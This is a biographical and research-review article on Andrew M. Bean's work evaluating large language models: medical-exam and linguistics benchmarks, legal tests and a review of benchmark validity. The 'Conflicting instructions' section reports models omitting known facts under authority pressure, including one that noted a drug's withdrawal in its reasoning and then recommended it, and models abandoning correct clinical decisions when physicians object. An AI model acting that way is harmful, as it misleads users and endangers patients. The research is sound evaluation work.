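# Andrew M. Bean: career and research on evaluating large language models

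## Education, career and collaborators

Andrew M. Bean is a researcher who studies how to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He did much of this work as a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department that studies the social effects of digital technology, where Adam Mahdi and Luc Rocher supervised him. Since 2025 he has also worked with the information company Thomson Reuters. He is first author of a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks, which found that almost all of them had a weakness that could undermine the conclusions people draw from their scores. He also led a randomized study of how members of the public use chatbots for medical problems, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Participants who consulted a chatbot made no better decisions than those who used other sources. The Oxford Internet Institute's page *Andrew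 Bean* lists press coverage of both, including *The Guardian* and NBC News on the benchmarks and Reuters and *The New York Times* on the medical study.

A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on large amounts of text that responds to text by generating a likely sequence of words. LLMs can do tasks as varied as translating, programming and sitting exams, so it is hard to predict which of them a given model will do well. Researchers therefore measure and compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might contain a thousand questions from medical exams and score a model by the share it answers correctly. The ability or property that a benchmark's makers want to measure, such as reasoning or safety, is called the phenomenon.

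Construct validity is how well a test score reflects what the test's makers say it measures. If a country issued driving licences based only on a written theory test, someone who had never driven could get the top mark, even if the marking were flawless. Benchmarks can have the same problem. A model may score well because its training data included the questions, and a model that passes every medical exam may still be of little use to a sick person who does not know which symptoms to mention.

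### Education and posts

Bean received a bachelor's degree in applied mathematics from Yale University in 2017, according to his *cv*. His thesis was on directed Laplacian systems, sets of linear equations that describe networks whose links run one way. He then spent four years as an investment associate at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, where he modelled the possible returns of a $100 billion portfolio in different scenarios and developed algorithms for trading in fixed-income markets. In 2021 he worked as a data science consultant for HealthSherpa, an American health insurance marketplace. His work there included overseeing A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a page to randomly chosen users and compares what they do. Randomized trials use the same logic, which Bean returned to in the medical study.

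Bean completed a master's degree in Social Data Science at Oxford in 2022, with a thesis titled *Teaching AI to Cooperate with Human Partners through Rule-based Play*. That year he began a DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD) in the same subject on a Clarendon Scholarship, which the university awards to its top doctoral applicants. From 2023 to 2025 he also taught undergraduates in Stanford University's overseas programme in Oxford. He designed the course, which he describes as practical ethics for artificial intelligence, and used cases from AI to introduce ethical concepts. In 2025 he became a research intern at Thomson Reuters, on a team training the company's own LLM.

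Thomson Reuters launched its own large language model, Thomson, in August 2026. LawNext described Bean as the head of the company's evaluations team in *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026), and SiliconANGLE gave his title as senior research scientist in *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026). Imperial College London lists him in *People* as a senior researcher at the Frontier AI Research Lab, which the college and Thomson Reuters run together.

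It is unclear whether he has finished the doctorate. His Oxford Internet Institute profile, which is recent enough to include the *Nature Medicine* paper, still lists him as a DPhil student and gives no thesis title. He was still a doctoral student in May 2026 and held the Thomson Reuters post by that August.

His stated interests changed over the same years. In an older profile, the Oxford Internet Institute described his focus as cooperative artificial intelligence, meaning which kinds of cooperation between people and AI are possible and what developers would have to build to enable them. His technical background was then in language processing and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. By September 2023, his biography referred to human-AI teams, with LLMs as the main case. According to his newer Oxford profile, he studies how to build and evaluate AI agents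 "using user-centric experimental methods", and his topics at Imperial are LLM evaluation, construct validity and algorithmic bias. These newer descriptions include measurement but not reinforcement learning. He has been interested in how people work with AI since his master's thesis, which helps explain why a specialist in benchmarks went on to run experiments with people.

### Working groups

Mahdi works on digital health and on machine learning in the social sciences, and most of Bean's benchmark research comes from Mahdi's group, the Reasoning with Machines AI Lab. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, in *Reasoning with Machines AI Lab*, the group combines benchmarking with studies of how people use models and with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Harry Mayne, a doctoral student there, works on part of mechanistic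 interpretability, investigating whether LLMs can reliably explain their own decisions, according to the Oxford Internet Institute, in *Harry Mayne*. He also worked with Bean on LingOly, a benchmark of linguistic puzzles. Ryan Kearns contributes statistical expertise and, according to the Oxford Internet Institute, applies metrology, the scientific study of measurement, to AI evaluations. Karolina Korgul wrote with Bean and Mahdi on how eight models answered questions from Polish medical licensing exams.

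Rocher's group, Synthetic Society, studies how algorithms affect people. The Oxford Internet Institute lists press coverage of its work on subjects ranging from privacy in clinical data to chatbots that were more open to conspiracy theories when their answers were "warmer". The institute's announcement of the benchmark review, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), lists both of Bean's supervisors as senior authors on the review. The medical study also drew on the clinical expertise of the physician Rebecca Payne, who discussed the results alongside Bean in *The Doctor*, the British Medical Association's magazine.

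Hannah Rose Kirk, a fellow doctoral student, and Scott Hale brought Bean into research on human feedback, the ratings and preferences that developers collect from people to adjust a model's behaviour. In *publications*, Bean lists a 2023 survey of 95 papers on the subject with them, followed by PRISM, a dataset of conversations between LLMs and people from 75 countries. Bean also worked with Kirk and Hale on LingOly and on a dataset for measuring caste and religious stereotypes about India. The collaboration gave Bean practice in asking whose judgement decides that an answer is good, a question that benchmark scores tend to obscure.

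At Thomson Reuters his regular co-authors are Nabeel Seedat, Shengzhuang Chen and Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who leads the company's AI research. Their first joint paper, *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025), presents a way to choose a small sample of benchmark questions that predicts a model's full score. A full run of a large benchmark can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and a team training a model has to repeat it many times. Earlier methods chose the sample based on how existing models had done on every question, in one case using results from 319 models. This is expensive and assumes that future models will fail on the same questions. Bean and colleagues instead had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate each question from 0 to 5 on sixteen demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the social sciences. They then grouped questions with similar ratings into clusters and tested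 a new model on one question per cluster.

The prediction combines two estimates. The first is the model's average result on the sample, with more weight for questions from larger clusters. The second uses the ratings to estimate how the model would do on the remaining questions. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks, a sample of 0.25% of the questions predicted full scores with a mean error of 3.2%. Running a benchmark this way takes far less computation, but it does not improve construct validity, because the method predicts the benchmark's score whether or not that score is misleading.

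The later papers with this group turn to law. The Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab, in *Publications*, summarises *ContractScrub* (2026), for which experienced lawyers planted errors such as broken cross-references in 44 contracts. Only one of nine models found more than 75% of the planted errors on average, although the models score well on general benchmarks that supposedly cover the same skills. *InsufficiencyBench* (2026) tests whether a model requests missing details or answers based on unstated assumptions when a lay person's legal question omits the jurisdiction or the dates. The technical report on the company's model, *Thomson* (2026), includes a related test of 144 legal queries. All of them are incomplete, so the score cannot show whether a model also requests clarification when a question is complete.

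Bean is one of that report's five primary authors. According to LawNext, he told reporters at the launch that hundreds of experts had helped decide what the model should learn, written examples of good answers, and judged its output against rival models' in blind comparisons. One in-house test scores legal research answers on completeness and on whether their citations support their claims. With access to the company's legal content, Thomson scored higher than OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

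The choice of rivals made Thomson look better. Chen, Parker and colleagues give fuller results for legal research in *Thomson*, and three other models score higher than Thomson's 88.9%, led by Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.8%. The open model on which the company built Thomson already reaches 87.3%. Thomson looks better in the blind comparisons on legal questions, where experts preferred it to OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol in 57% of cases and preferred GPT 5.6 Sol in 33%. All of these figures come from the company that sells the model, though it has released a smaller version that outsiders can test.

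### Evidence to the House of Lords and the Delphi study

In September 2023, Bean, Kirk and four other researchers from the institute submitted evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into LLMs, in response to its call for evidence. They wrote as individuals, not on behalf of the institute. *Written evidence (LLM0074)* defines a hazard as a potential source of an adverse outcome, a harm as the outcome itself, and a risk as the likelihood that the hazard leads to harm, together with the impact. By these definitions, an LLM is a hazard, and the risk depends on who uses it and for what. For example, a model that invents facts is a serious problem in a newsroom but may be what a novelist wants.

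They expected people to lose trust as machine-made text became indistinguishable from human writing, and to lose common ground as models adapted to each user. They also feared deliberate misuse for fraud and harassment. Their most distinctive concern was that a few companies and a few paid raters would set the values of systems that millions use. They cited an Anthropic paper in which 20 people had supplied 80% of the feedback data, and an OpenAI paper in which five people had supplied half. They were sceptical about the risk of human extinction. They wrote that AI at that time was "meaningfully different from what would be necessary to pose a threat to humanity", and that concrete harms deserved priority unless further advances made the larger danger more plausible. They were judging the systems of 2023, and models have advanced a great deal since.

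The passage on benchmarks anticipates much of Bean's later work. The group warned that models quickly reach the top of the scale on narrow benchmarks, and that the scores then give an over-confident picture of their abilities. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, makes this worse because the model can repeat what it has seen. They asked for suites that cover many abilities and for tests that researchers keep updating with new, deliberately difficult examples. They added that safety tests should count the harmless requests a model refuses as well as the harmful ones it lets through. They also complained that narrow tests do not generalise to realistic problems, which is a concern about construct validity, though they did not use the term. Among these proposals, only the item on scalable oversight, which concerns tasks too complex for humans to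 judge fully, has a person and a model working together.

The group gave qualified support to the British government's approach to AI regulation, which left each existing regulator to deal with AI in its own field. They argued that the harms were too varied, and the technology was changing too quickly, for a single law to cover. But the government had given the regulators no new powers or funding. Bean and colleagues suggested charging companies that develop or use LLMs a small fee, like the one that funds the data protection regulator, and giving a statutory footing to the forum in which British regulators coordinate their digital work. They also wanted developers who release models openly to document the training data, and called Meta's vague description of Llama 2's training data irresponsible. The specific tools they listed included watermarks, supervised trials before release, and audits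 for bias and robustness, though they conceded that watermarking still faced serious obstacles and that AI auditing was at an early stage.

Bean also co-authored *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study in which 272 experts anonymously rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts read one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. Assuming business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Five stayed above 10% even assuming that governments and companies took pragmatic countermeasures. A catastrophic outcome meant more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, so these percentages are not odds of mass death. Saeri and colleagues present them as summaries of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

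Bean is one of well over a hundred authors, and the paper credits five others with its design and analysis. It reports the experts' answers only in aggregate, so it doesn't show what Bean himself estimated, and the contrast with the 2023 evidence doesn't suggest that he has changed his mind.

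## Tests of models on their own

Most of Bean's benchmark studies involve no users. The researchers write or collect the questions, send them to every model in the same form and mark the answers. This lets them change one thing at a time, such as the spelling of a puzzle or the person giving an order, and see whether the answers change.

### Polish medical exams

In *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?*, Bean, Korgul and colleagues (2023) looked for questions that different models got wrong on the LEK, a Polish medical licensing exam. Developers usually publish only one score per benchmark, and two models that both score 80% might miss the same questions or entirely different ones. The difference matters to a hospital that hopes to catch one model's mistakes by asking another.

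Each sitting of the LEK has 200 questions with five options each, and the pass mark is 56%. The team collected five sittings, from spring 2021 to spring 2023. They removed 25 questions that the examiners had found inaccurate and 101 repeats, which left 874. Collecting the questions takes a lot of manual work, so developers are unlikely to have trained their models on them. Results from the roughly 8,000 people at each sitting are also published for every question, which the most common medical benchmarks do not offer.

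An early version of the study covered eight models. GPT-4 Turbo led with 82%, according to Bean's list of publications, and the next four scored around 63%. The team later expanded the study to 16 models, and OpenAI's GPT-4o came first with 84.2%, slightly above the human average of 82.1%. The scores date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced all of these models. The comparison with humans also needs some care because, as Bean and colleagues point out, most people who sit the exam pass it, and passing alone does not make anyone a doctor.

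To compare errors, the team gave each model a 1 for every right answer and a 0 for every wrong one, then correlated these scores for each pair of models. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models got exactly the same questions right, while 0 would mean that one model's result on a question wouldn't help predict the other's. The correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.62 among the eight early models and from 0.39 to 0.58 among the seven leading models in the later version.

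Suppose two models each answer 80% of the questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on 4% of the questions. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 12%, and when one model is wrong the other is wrong 60% of the time instead of 20%. A second model is therefore a weaker check than it would be if the mistakes were unrelated, although the two may still choose different wrong options, which would show that at least one is wrong. Shared origins do not fully explain the overlap. GPT-4o and Claude Opus come from rival companies, yet their mistakes were as strongly correlated as those of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which are closely related models.

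The models' results matched people's much less closely. The exam's index of difficulty averages the scores of the top and bottom 27% of test takers, so it is higher for easier questions. Its correlation with the models' results was between 0.07 and 0.16 in the early version and between 0.09 and 0.13 in the later one. The average score of all test takers correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.20 to 0.29. Even at 0.29, how difficult people find a question accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in whether a model answers it correctly, so a doctor who finds a question easy can't infer much about whether the model will get it right.

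All seven leading models scored below the test takers on medical jurisprudence. Bean and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data mixes the laws of many countries, especially the United States, while the exam covers only Polish law. On public health, GPT-4o scored about 12 points higher than the test takers.

They expected such patterns to persist, because developers build new models in similar ways from similar data. But two years later, in *Scales++*, Bean and colleagues called this a "fragile assumption". The Polish results are consistent with both views. GPT-3.5, one of the older models, had correlations of 0.33 to 0.46 with the seven leading models, while Meditron, an older model specialised in medicine, had correlations of only 0.15 to 0.23.

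*Scales++* avoids the assumption by rating the questions themselves, which also cuts the number of model calls needed up front more than 18-fold. A lighter version uses a small neural network to predict the ratings and can process the whole Open LLM Leaderboard in under 20 minutes. The method also works on a new benchmark that no model has been tested on yet. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, a 2% sample predicted full scores with a mean error of 2.9%. That is accurate enough to follow a model's progress during training, but not to rank two models that are a point apart.

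Bean and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in the Polish exam's multiple-choice format. One of the five options is always right, so a model never has to notice when the right answer is missing. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) tested models on altered questions that either required them to judge several statements or had no correct option, in which case the model should have declined to choose. Accuracy fell substantially on both kinds of question, so high scores on the standard exam depend partly on its format. Only one model, Med-Phi, did better on the questions without a correct option than on the originals.

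### Linguistics puzzles

Bean and colleagues chose the Polish exam partly because it was unlikely to be in the models' training data. A test of reasoning needs more than new questions, though, because a model may be able to answer a new question from prior knowledge. Bean and seven co-authors designed the LingOly benchmark to measure how much of a score comes from such knowledge. They presented it in 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

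LingOly's puzzles come from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical puzzle gives some words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the grammar and translate new ones. According to Bean's list of publications, LingOly has 1,133 problems at five levels of difficulty in more than 90 languages. Most of these languages are low-resource, meaning there is little text in them for a model to learn from.

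One of the competition's puzzles involves the Turkish ending for "without", which works like the English "-less". Some ordinary Turkish words show how a solver can find the rule. *Ev* ("house") becomes *evsiz* ("homeless") and *diş* ("tooth") becomes *dişsiz* ("toothless"), but *tuz* ("salt") becomes *tuzsuz* and *kol* ("arm") becomes *kolsuz*. The ending depends on the noun's last vowel, with *-siz* after e or i and *-suz* after o or u. The solver can then form *sonsuz* ("endless") from *son* ("end") without having seen the word before. The full rule has two more forms, *-süz* after ö or ü and *-sız* after a or ı.

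A model that already knows Turkish can answer without using the clues. To detect this, Bean's team also asked the questions with the necessary clues removed. Nobody can deduce the answers without those clues, so any correct ones must come from memory, knowledge of the language or luck. The score on this version is the no-context baseline, and the gap between it and the normal score is an estimate of what the model worked out from the clues. The estimate is conservative, because the model might have been able to work out some of the answers it already knew.

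On the harder problems, the best of 11 models answered 38.7% correctly. The abstract describes this as a "24.7% improvement" over the no-context baseline, which most likely means 24.7 percentage points. The baseline would then be 14%, so the model could get more than a third of its score without the clues. A relative improvement of 24.7% would imply a baseline of 31%, which is implausibly high for languages this obscure.

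OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did best on puzzles where prior knowledge could help. It completely solved 19 LingOly puzzles, according to *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025). Only four of the 19 came from the two hardest levels, and most involved well-known languages such as Italian, Japanese, Turkish and Finnish.

In *LingOly-TOO* (2025), Khouja, Yang and colleagues tried to remove the advantage instead of subtracting it. Jude Khouja, Lingyi Yang, Karolina Korgul and Simi Hellsten share first authorship, and Bean and Mahdi share last authorship. The team respelled the foreign language in 82 puzzles in up to six ways, so that a model could no longer recognise the language but could still solve each puzzle by the same steps.

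Respelling takes some care, as the Turkish puzzle shows. Swapping e with o and i with u turns *ev* and *evsiz* into *ov* and *ovsuz*, and *tuz* and *tuzsuz* into *tiz* and *tizsiz*. The ending still follows the vowel before it in a regular way. But swapping only i and u turns *evsiz* into *evsuz* and *kolsuz* into *kolsiz*. The vowels then no longer match in any natural way, and the pattern is much harder to find. Khouja and colleagues therefore wrote separate respelling rules for each puzzle, and two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad confirmed on a sample that the puzzles remained solvable. With the clues removed, GPT-4o scored 8% on the original puzzles and 2% on the respelled ones, so respelling removed most of what it could answer without reasoning.

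The top score fell from about 59% on the original puzzles to 48% on the respelled ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 achieved the 48%, with 81% on the easiest level and 31% on the hardest. When Khouja and colleagues counted only the worst result among the different spellings of each question, GPT-5's score fell to 29%. A model that had fully worked out the grammar should not depend so much on the spelling. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to newer models.

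Strange spellings might make a puzzle harder for anyone, so part of the drop may have nothing to do with lost knowledge. To check this, the team randomly assigned 172 people to original or respelled versions of six easier puzzles. People scored 5.7 points lower on the respelled versions. On the same puzzles, the models' scores fell by 8.6 points on average, but the reasoning models' fell by 5.8, about the same as people's. Unfamiliar spelling could therefore account for the reasoning models' whole loss on easy puzzles.

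The results for individual languages are stronger evidence that models were relying on knowledge. Scores fell by 59 points on a Japanese puzzle and a Finnish one, and at the two hardest levels the drop was generally larger for languages with more speakers. Scores also fell on five puzzles from the 2025 competition that were not yet online, so the models can't simply have been repeating memorised answers.

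Khouja and colleagues gave no credit for answers that were nearly right. They defend this with a question that asked for "your iguana", with a plural "your", in Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua. The answer is *kahmanama*, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote *kahmana*. Most of the letters are correct, but the puzzle had already supplied *kahma*, the word for iguana, and the model put the wrong form of "your" in the wrong place. A score based on similar spelling would have rewarded it for copying. The drawback of strict marking is that a solver who has found most of the rules scores the same as one who has found none.

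### Conflicting instructions

Every question in these exams and puzzles has a correct answer, and nobody wants the model to give a different one. *To Whom Do Language Models Align?*, a 2026 study that Bean worked on, tests what models do when the people involved want different things, as they often do in professional work. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists the study on its site.

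A principal is someone an agent acts for, as a lawyer acts for a client. A model in a hospital may have to answer to both the user and the hospital's management, and it should also respect the standards of the medical profession. Its principal hierarchy is the order in which it prioritizes them when they conflict. Developers publish rules about what this order should be, but the study infers it from how models behave.

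In one kind of case, a hospital administrator tells the model to cut costs in a way that conflicts with the medical evidence. The model will comply if it puts the institution ahead of professional standards, and otherwise refuse. The researchers tested ten frontier models (the most capable available) on 7,136 such scenarios in medicine and law.

None of the orderings was stable. Models upheld professional standards when asked for advice, but often failed to when asked to carry out a task with the same content, such as drafting a document. For example, a model might warn against a treatment when a manager asks whether it is suitable, but write instructions for using it when asked to.

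The main reason was what the researchers call knowledge omission. The models had the relevant facts, as their other answers showed, but left them out of their work. In one case, a reasoning model noted in its written reasoning that a drug had been withdrawn, then recommended it under pressure from an authority without mentioning the withdrawal. A likely explanation is that someone who requests advice is asking directly for the fact that makes a plan unsafe, while a model can finish a draft without that fact. The results fit this explanation, but they do not show what in the models' training produces the difference.

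Whether models prioritized users or authorities also differed between medicine and law, and the patterns varied between model families. A law firm therefore can't rely on a hospital's test of the same model. Neither can rely on a test that covers only requests for advice, since people also use these systems to write letters, contracts and treatment plans.

Other researchers have found that recent models also change their answers when several doctors disagree with them. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) measures how often a model abandons a correct decision when physicians object. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 2.8% of cases with one objecting physician and 39.8% with three. For Qwen3.7-plus, the figure rose from 2.6% to 28.5%. A statement that a clinical guideline supported the original decision cut these rates to 0% for Claude and below 1% for Qwen. But neither model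 checked the guideline, so the same statement might be just as effective at making them keep a wrong decision.

### Explanations and stereotypes

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which Bean co-wrote, tests counterfactual explanations, in which a model describes what would have to be different for it to decide otherwise. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease, and adds that it would have predicted low risk if his blood pressure had been 110.

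This explanation is valid if the model predicts low risk when someone enters 110 in a new conversation. It is minimal if no smaller change would have changed the prediction. If the prediction already changes at 130, the explanation is valid but gives the doctor a poor idea of where the change happens.

To find that line, Mayne and colleagues built three simple tasks about income, house prices and heart disease, with two to four features each. They then asked seven models for a prediction on every possible combination of feature values, including 1,936 imaginary patients in the heart disease task. This let them check each model's explanations against its complete set of decisions.

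When the researchers asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave a valid one but changed far too much. OpenAI's o3 was valid every time, but on the heart disease task it overshot the smallest sufficient change by an average of half the range of the data. Asked to raise a house's value above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models changed too little, and on the income task the average share of valid counterfactuals fell from 97% to 36%. More capable models and models that reason at length did no better.

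The team reworded the income task 50 times for one model, and 91% of its failed explanations failed under every wording, so unstable predictions did not cause the failures. The models could also calculate how far apart two cases were. The remaining possibility, given in the paper's title, is that models cannot predict their own behaviour well enough to explain it this way. The tasks use much simpler data than real medical records, but there is little reason to expect better explanations when a decision depends on more features.

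Bean also contributed to *Indian-BhED* (2023), a benchmark that tests for bias by checking which of two sentences a model prefers. Khyati Khandelwal and four colleagues collected 229 English examples about India, 106 on caste and 123 on religion, each pairing a stereotype with its opposite. Half of the caste examples contain positive stereotypes of Brahmins, traditionally the highest caste, and another 40% contain negative stereotypes of Dalits, whom the caste system treated as untouchable.

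An unbiased model would prefer the stereotype about half the time. GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and GPT-3.5 preferred it in 63–79% of the caste examples and 69–72% of the religious ones. Most of the models tested showed a stronger bias on caste and religion than on gender and race, the subjects Western research has concentrated on. These models are now several generations old, and a preference between two prepared sentences does not show how often they would write something similar in ordinary conversation.

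People appear in all this research only as a standard of comparison or as part of a prompt. The Polish medical graduates took their exam without a model, the 172 volunteers solved the puzzles themselves, and the administrators and physicians existed only in text that researchers had written. This lets the tests isolate the effect of a missing clue or a differently worded request. But somebody who knows what matters has already chosen what to tell the model, whereas a patient at home has to make that choice alone and then decide whether to believe the reply.

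## Reviews of how benchmarks and human feedback are designed

Bean has also worked on two large reviews of other researchers' methods. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023), presented at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, surveyed 95 papers on human feedback. In the usual method of training on this feedback, people compare several answers from a model and choose the best. Researchers train a reward model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

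Kirk and colleagues named five open problems. First, people's values differ, and words such as "harmless" hide the differences because everyone approves of them but interprets them differently. Second, papers use "preference" and "value" for anything from a taste in style to a moral principle. Third, raters see only a tiny part of what a model might write, so it is unclear how well their judgements apply to new cases. Fourth, it is hard to turn an idea into a rating question. In two of the papers, for example, raters judged how good a summary was for its length, although people may want different things from a summary. Fifth, the raters are few and unrepresentative. Most papers relied on fewer than 100 people, and only nine of the 50 papers on training LLMs properly documented who the raters were.

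Benchmark makers face a similar difficulty when they turn "reasoning" or "safety" into scored questions. Two years later, Bean led a much larger review of how well they do this.

### How the benchmark review worked

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". Many of these only reported how a new technique scored on existing benchmarks, so the team used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to screen the titles and abstracts and discard articles that did not introduce a benchmark for text or images. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining 522 articles and kept 445.

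The automatic step probably discarded some relevant articles. In a random sample of 50 articles, GPT-4o mini kept eight of the nine that a human reader would have kept. At that rate, it would have discarded about 55 relevant articles in all, though nine is too few for a precise estimate.

The experts answered the same questions about every article, which followed the steps researchers take from a phenomenon to a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, a widely used OpenAI benchmark of school maths problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to solve word problems, such as how much money a baker has left after selling 12 loaves at £3 each and paying £10 for flour. The metric is exact match, so only 26 earns a point. The claim is what the researchers conclude from the total score, such as that one model reasons better than another.

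A benchmark can go wrong at any of these steps, and psychologists have names for several of the qualities it needs:

- Content validity means that the questions cover every important part of the phenomenon. A maths test made up only of additions lacks it.
- Ecological validity means that the task resembles real use. Writing a database query for a user's request has more of it than answering a multiple-choice question about query syntax.
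- Predictive validity means that scores forecast later performance. A medical exam would have it if the models that scored higher also gave patients more useful help, which Bean's medical study put to the test.
- Convergent validity means that tests of the same phenomenon agree, so two maths benchmarks should rank models in a similar order. Its counterpart, discriminant validity, means that a maths benchmark agrees less with a history quiz than with another maths benchmark.

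### What the reviewers found

Most articles (78.2%) defined the phenomenon their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of these definitions contested. Researchers can easily agree on what finding a route across a two-dimensional map means, but not on what "harmlessness" means. In 61.2% of cases the phenomenon also had several parts. "Agentic capabilities", for example, include recognising what a user wants and producing output in the right structure, so a single low score does not show which of them failed.

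Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used at least some constructed tasks, such as reading an invented conversation and working out what each speaker believes. An artificial task, like the puzzles in Bean's own LingOly, can still be a good test, but its makers need some other reason to think the results apply beyond the test.

Many benchmark makers used whatever questions were readily available, a practice known as convenience sampling. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American maths competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model that does well might still fail on the same problems with larger numbers.

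Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a benchmark of 100 questions, a model that scores 84 is not clearly better than one that scores 80, because two equally good models can easily score four points apart by chance. About half of the articles (53.4%) included evidence that their benchmark was valid.

Overstated claims were much less of a problem. The reviewers found the claims consistent with the scope of the article's own definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in only 18. If people overinterpret benchmark scores, they probably do much of it after publication.

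The best-known finding is that nearly every article had a weakness in at least one of the five areas the team examined. This is a demanding standard, since a benchmark that did well in four areas still counted as having a weakness. If benchmarks had a 60% chance of passing in each area, independently of the others, about 8% would pass in all five.

### The eight recommendations

Bean and colleagues turned the findings into eight recommendations with a checklist of 28 items, and applied the recommendations to GSM8K.

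| Recommendation | What benchmark makers should do | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Say what the benchmark covers and leaves out, and measure its parts separately | Clear definition, but mixes reading comprehension with logical reasoning |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for other skills, such as following format rules | Also requires arithmetic; the makers gave their own model a calculator but did not make it part of the benchmark |
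| Construct a representative dataset | Sample from the full range of possible questions and vary the wording | Diverse questions that people checked, but no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Name the source and compare results with the original | Does not apply, because the makers created new questions |
| Prepare for contamination | Test for it and keep some questions secret | Needs secret questions and a way to detect leaks |
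| Use statistical methods | Report uncertainty and justify the number of questions | Large sample, with standard deviations over several runs |
| Conduct an error analysis | Find out which questions models fail and why | None |
| Justify construct validity | Explain why the task and metric suit the phenomenon | Compares itself with older maths benchmarks, but does not explain how maths problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

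Some of the fixes are simple. To see how much reading and reasoning each contribute, researchers could rate how much of each skill a question requires, in a similar way to *Scales++*. To remove the arithmetic, they could let a model answer the baker question with "12 × 3 − 10" and have the scoring program calculate the result. They could also add a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to keep the benchmark out of their training data.

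This cannot help with models that have already seen the questions. Other researchers wrote new problems like those in GSM8K, and models scored significantly lower on them, which suggests contamination. Even so, Bean and colleagues call GSM8K "generally valid" as a measure of grade-school maths. They object mainly to treating its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning.

Little of this advice is new. Bean, Hafner and colleagues wrote in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, an opinion article for the AI publication Transformer, that one of the study's peer reviewers described the recommendations as "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper". The review adds evidence of how often benchmark makers neglect these practices.

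### How reliable the figures are

To check their consistency, the team had two reviewers independently assess 46 of the articles. The pairs gave the same answer 68.1% of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.524. Kappa measures agreement after accounting for chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than expected by chance.

Agreement varied widely between questions around this moderate average. Reviewers nearly always agreed on whether a task looked like a plausible test of the phenomenon (0.927). They agreed little more than chance on whether an article defined its phenomenon (0.073), how it sampled its questions (0.122) and how realistic its tasks were (0.146). Some of the review's main findings rest on those three questions. On definitions, the pairs agreed about 54% of the time. Two people who each said "yes" to a random 78% of articles would agree about 66% of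 the time, so the 78.2% figure deserves little confidence. The 16.0% for statistics is probably more reliable, since error bars are easy to spot, but the team did not publish an agreement score for that question.

Some percentages also change between the results and the recommendations:

- The results say that 12.3% of benchmarks used only convenience sampling and another 27.0% used it in part, which makes 39.3%. The recommendations give 27.0% as the total.
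- According to the results, 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks and 38.2% used human exams or other existing sources. The recommendations give 38.2% for benchmarks and exams together, although the combined figure cannot be lower than 42.6%.
- The share that used an LLM to generate questions is 31.2% in the results, while the recommendations say that 47.5% added synthetic examples. The two categories may differ, but the paper does not explain how.
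- The 47.8% of contested definitions refers to articles that gave a definition, but the recommendations apply it to all benchmarks.

None of these differences would change the advice, but they matter to anyone who quotes a single figure. For example, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) repeat the 38% for reused data in a summary, also called *Measuring what matters*, on the website of Rocher's group.

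The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without presenting them at one of the six conferences. One example is GSM8K, which OpenAI published as a preprint. The review therefore describes academic practice up to 2024 better than it describes the tests that companies use to advertise their models.

### Validity or good reporting

Most of the review's figures describe what authors wrote about their benchmarks. For example, 53.4% of the articles included a discussion of validity, but a benchmark without one may still be a good test. Similarly, some checklist items only require benchmark makers to state a definition, give a rationale or discuss limitations, which they could do well for a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. Other items require more work, such as testing for contamination or measuring the effect of format rules.

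The checklist is still useful to someone choosing a benchmark. A hospital that wants a safe model can't tell whether a safety benchmark suits its purpose unless the benchmark's makers define safety. Bean and colleagues ask makers to publish their checklist answers in an appendix and explain any items they skipped. They do not expect every benchmark to satisfy every item.

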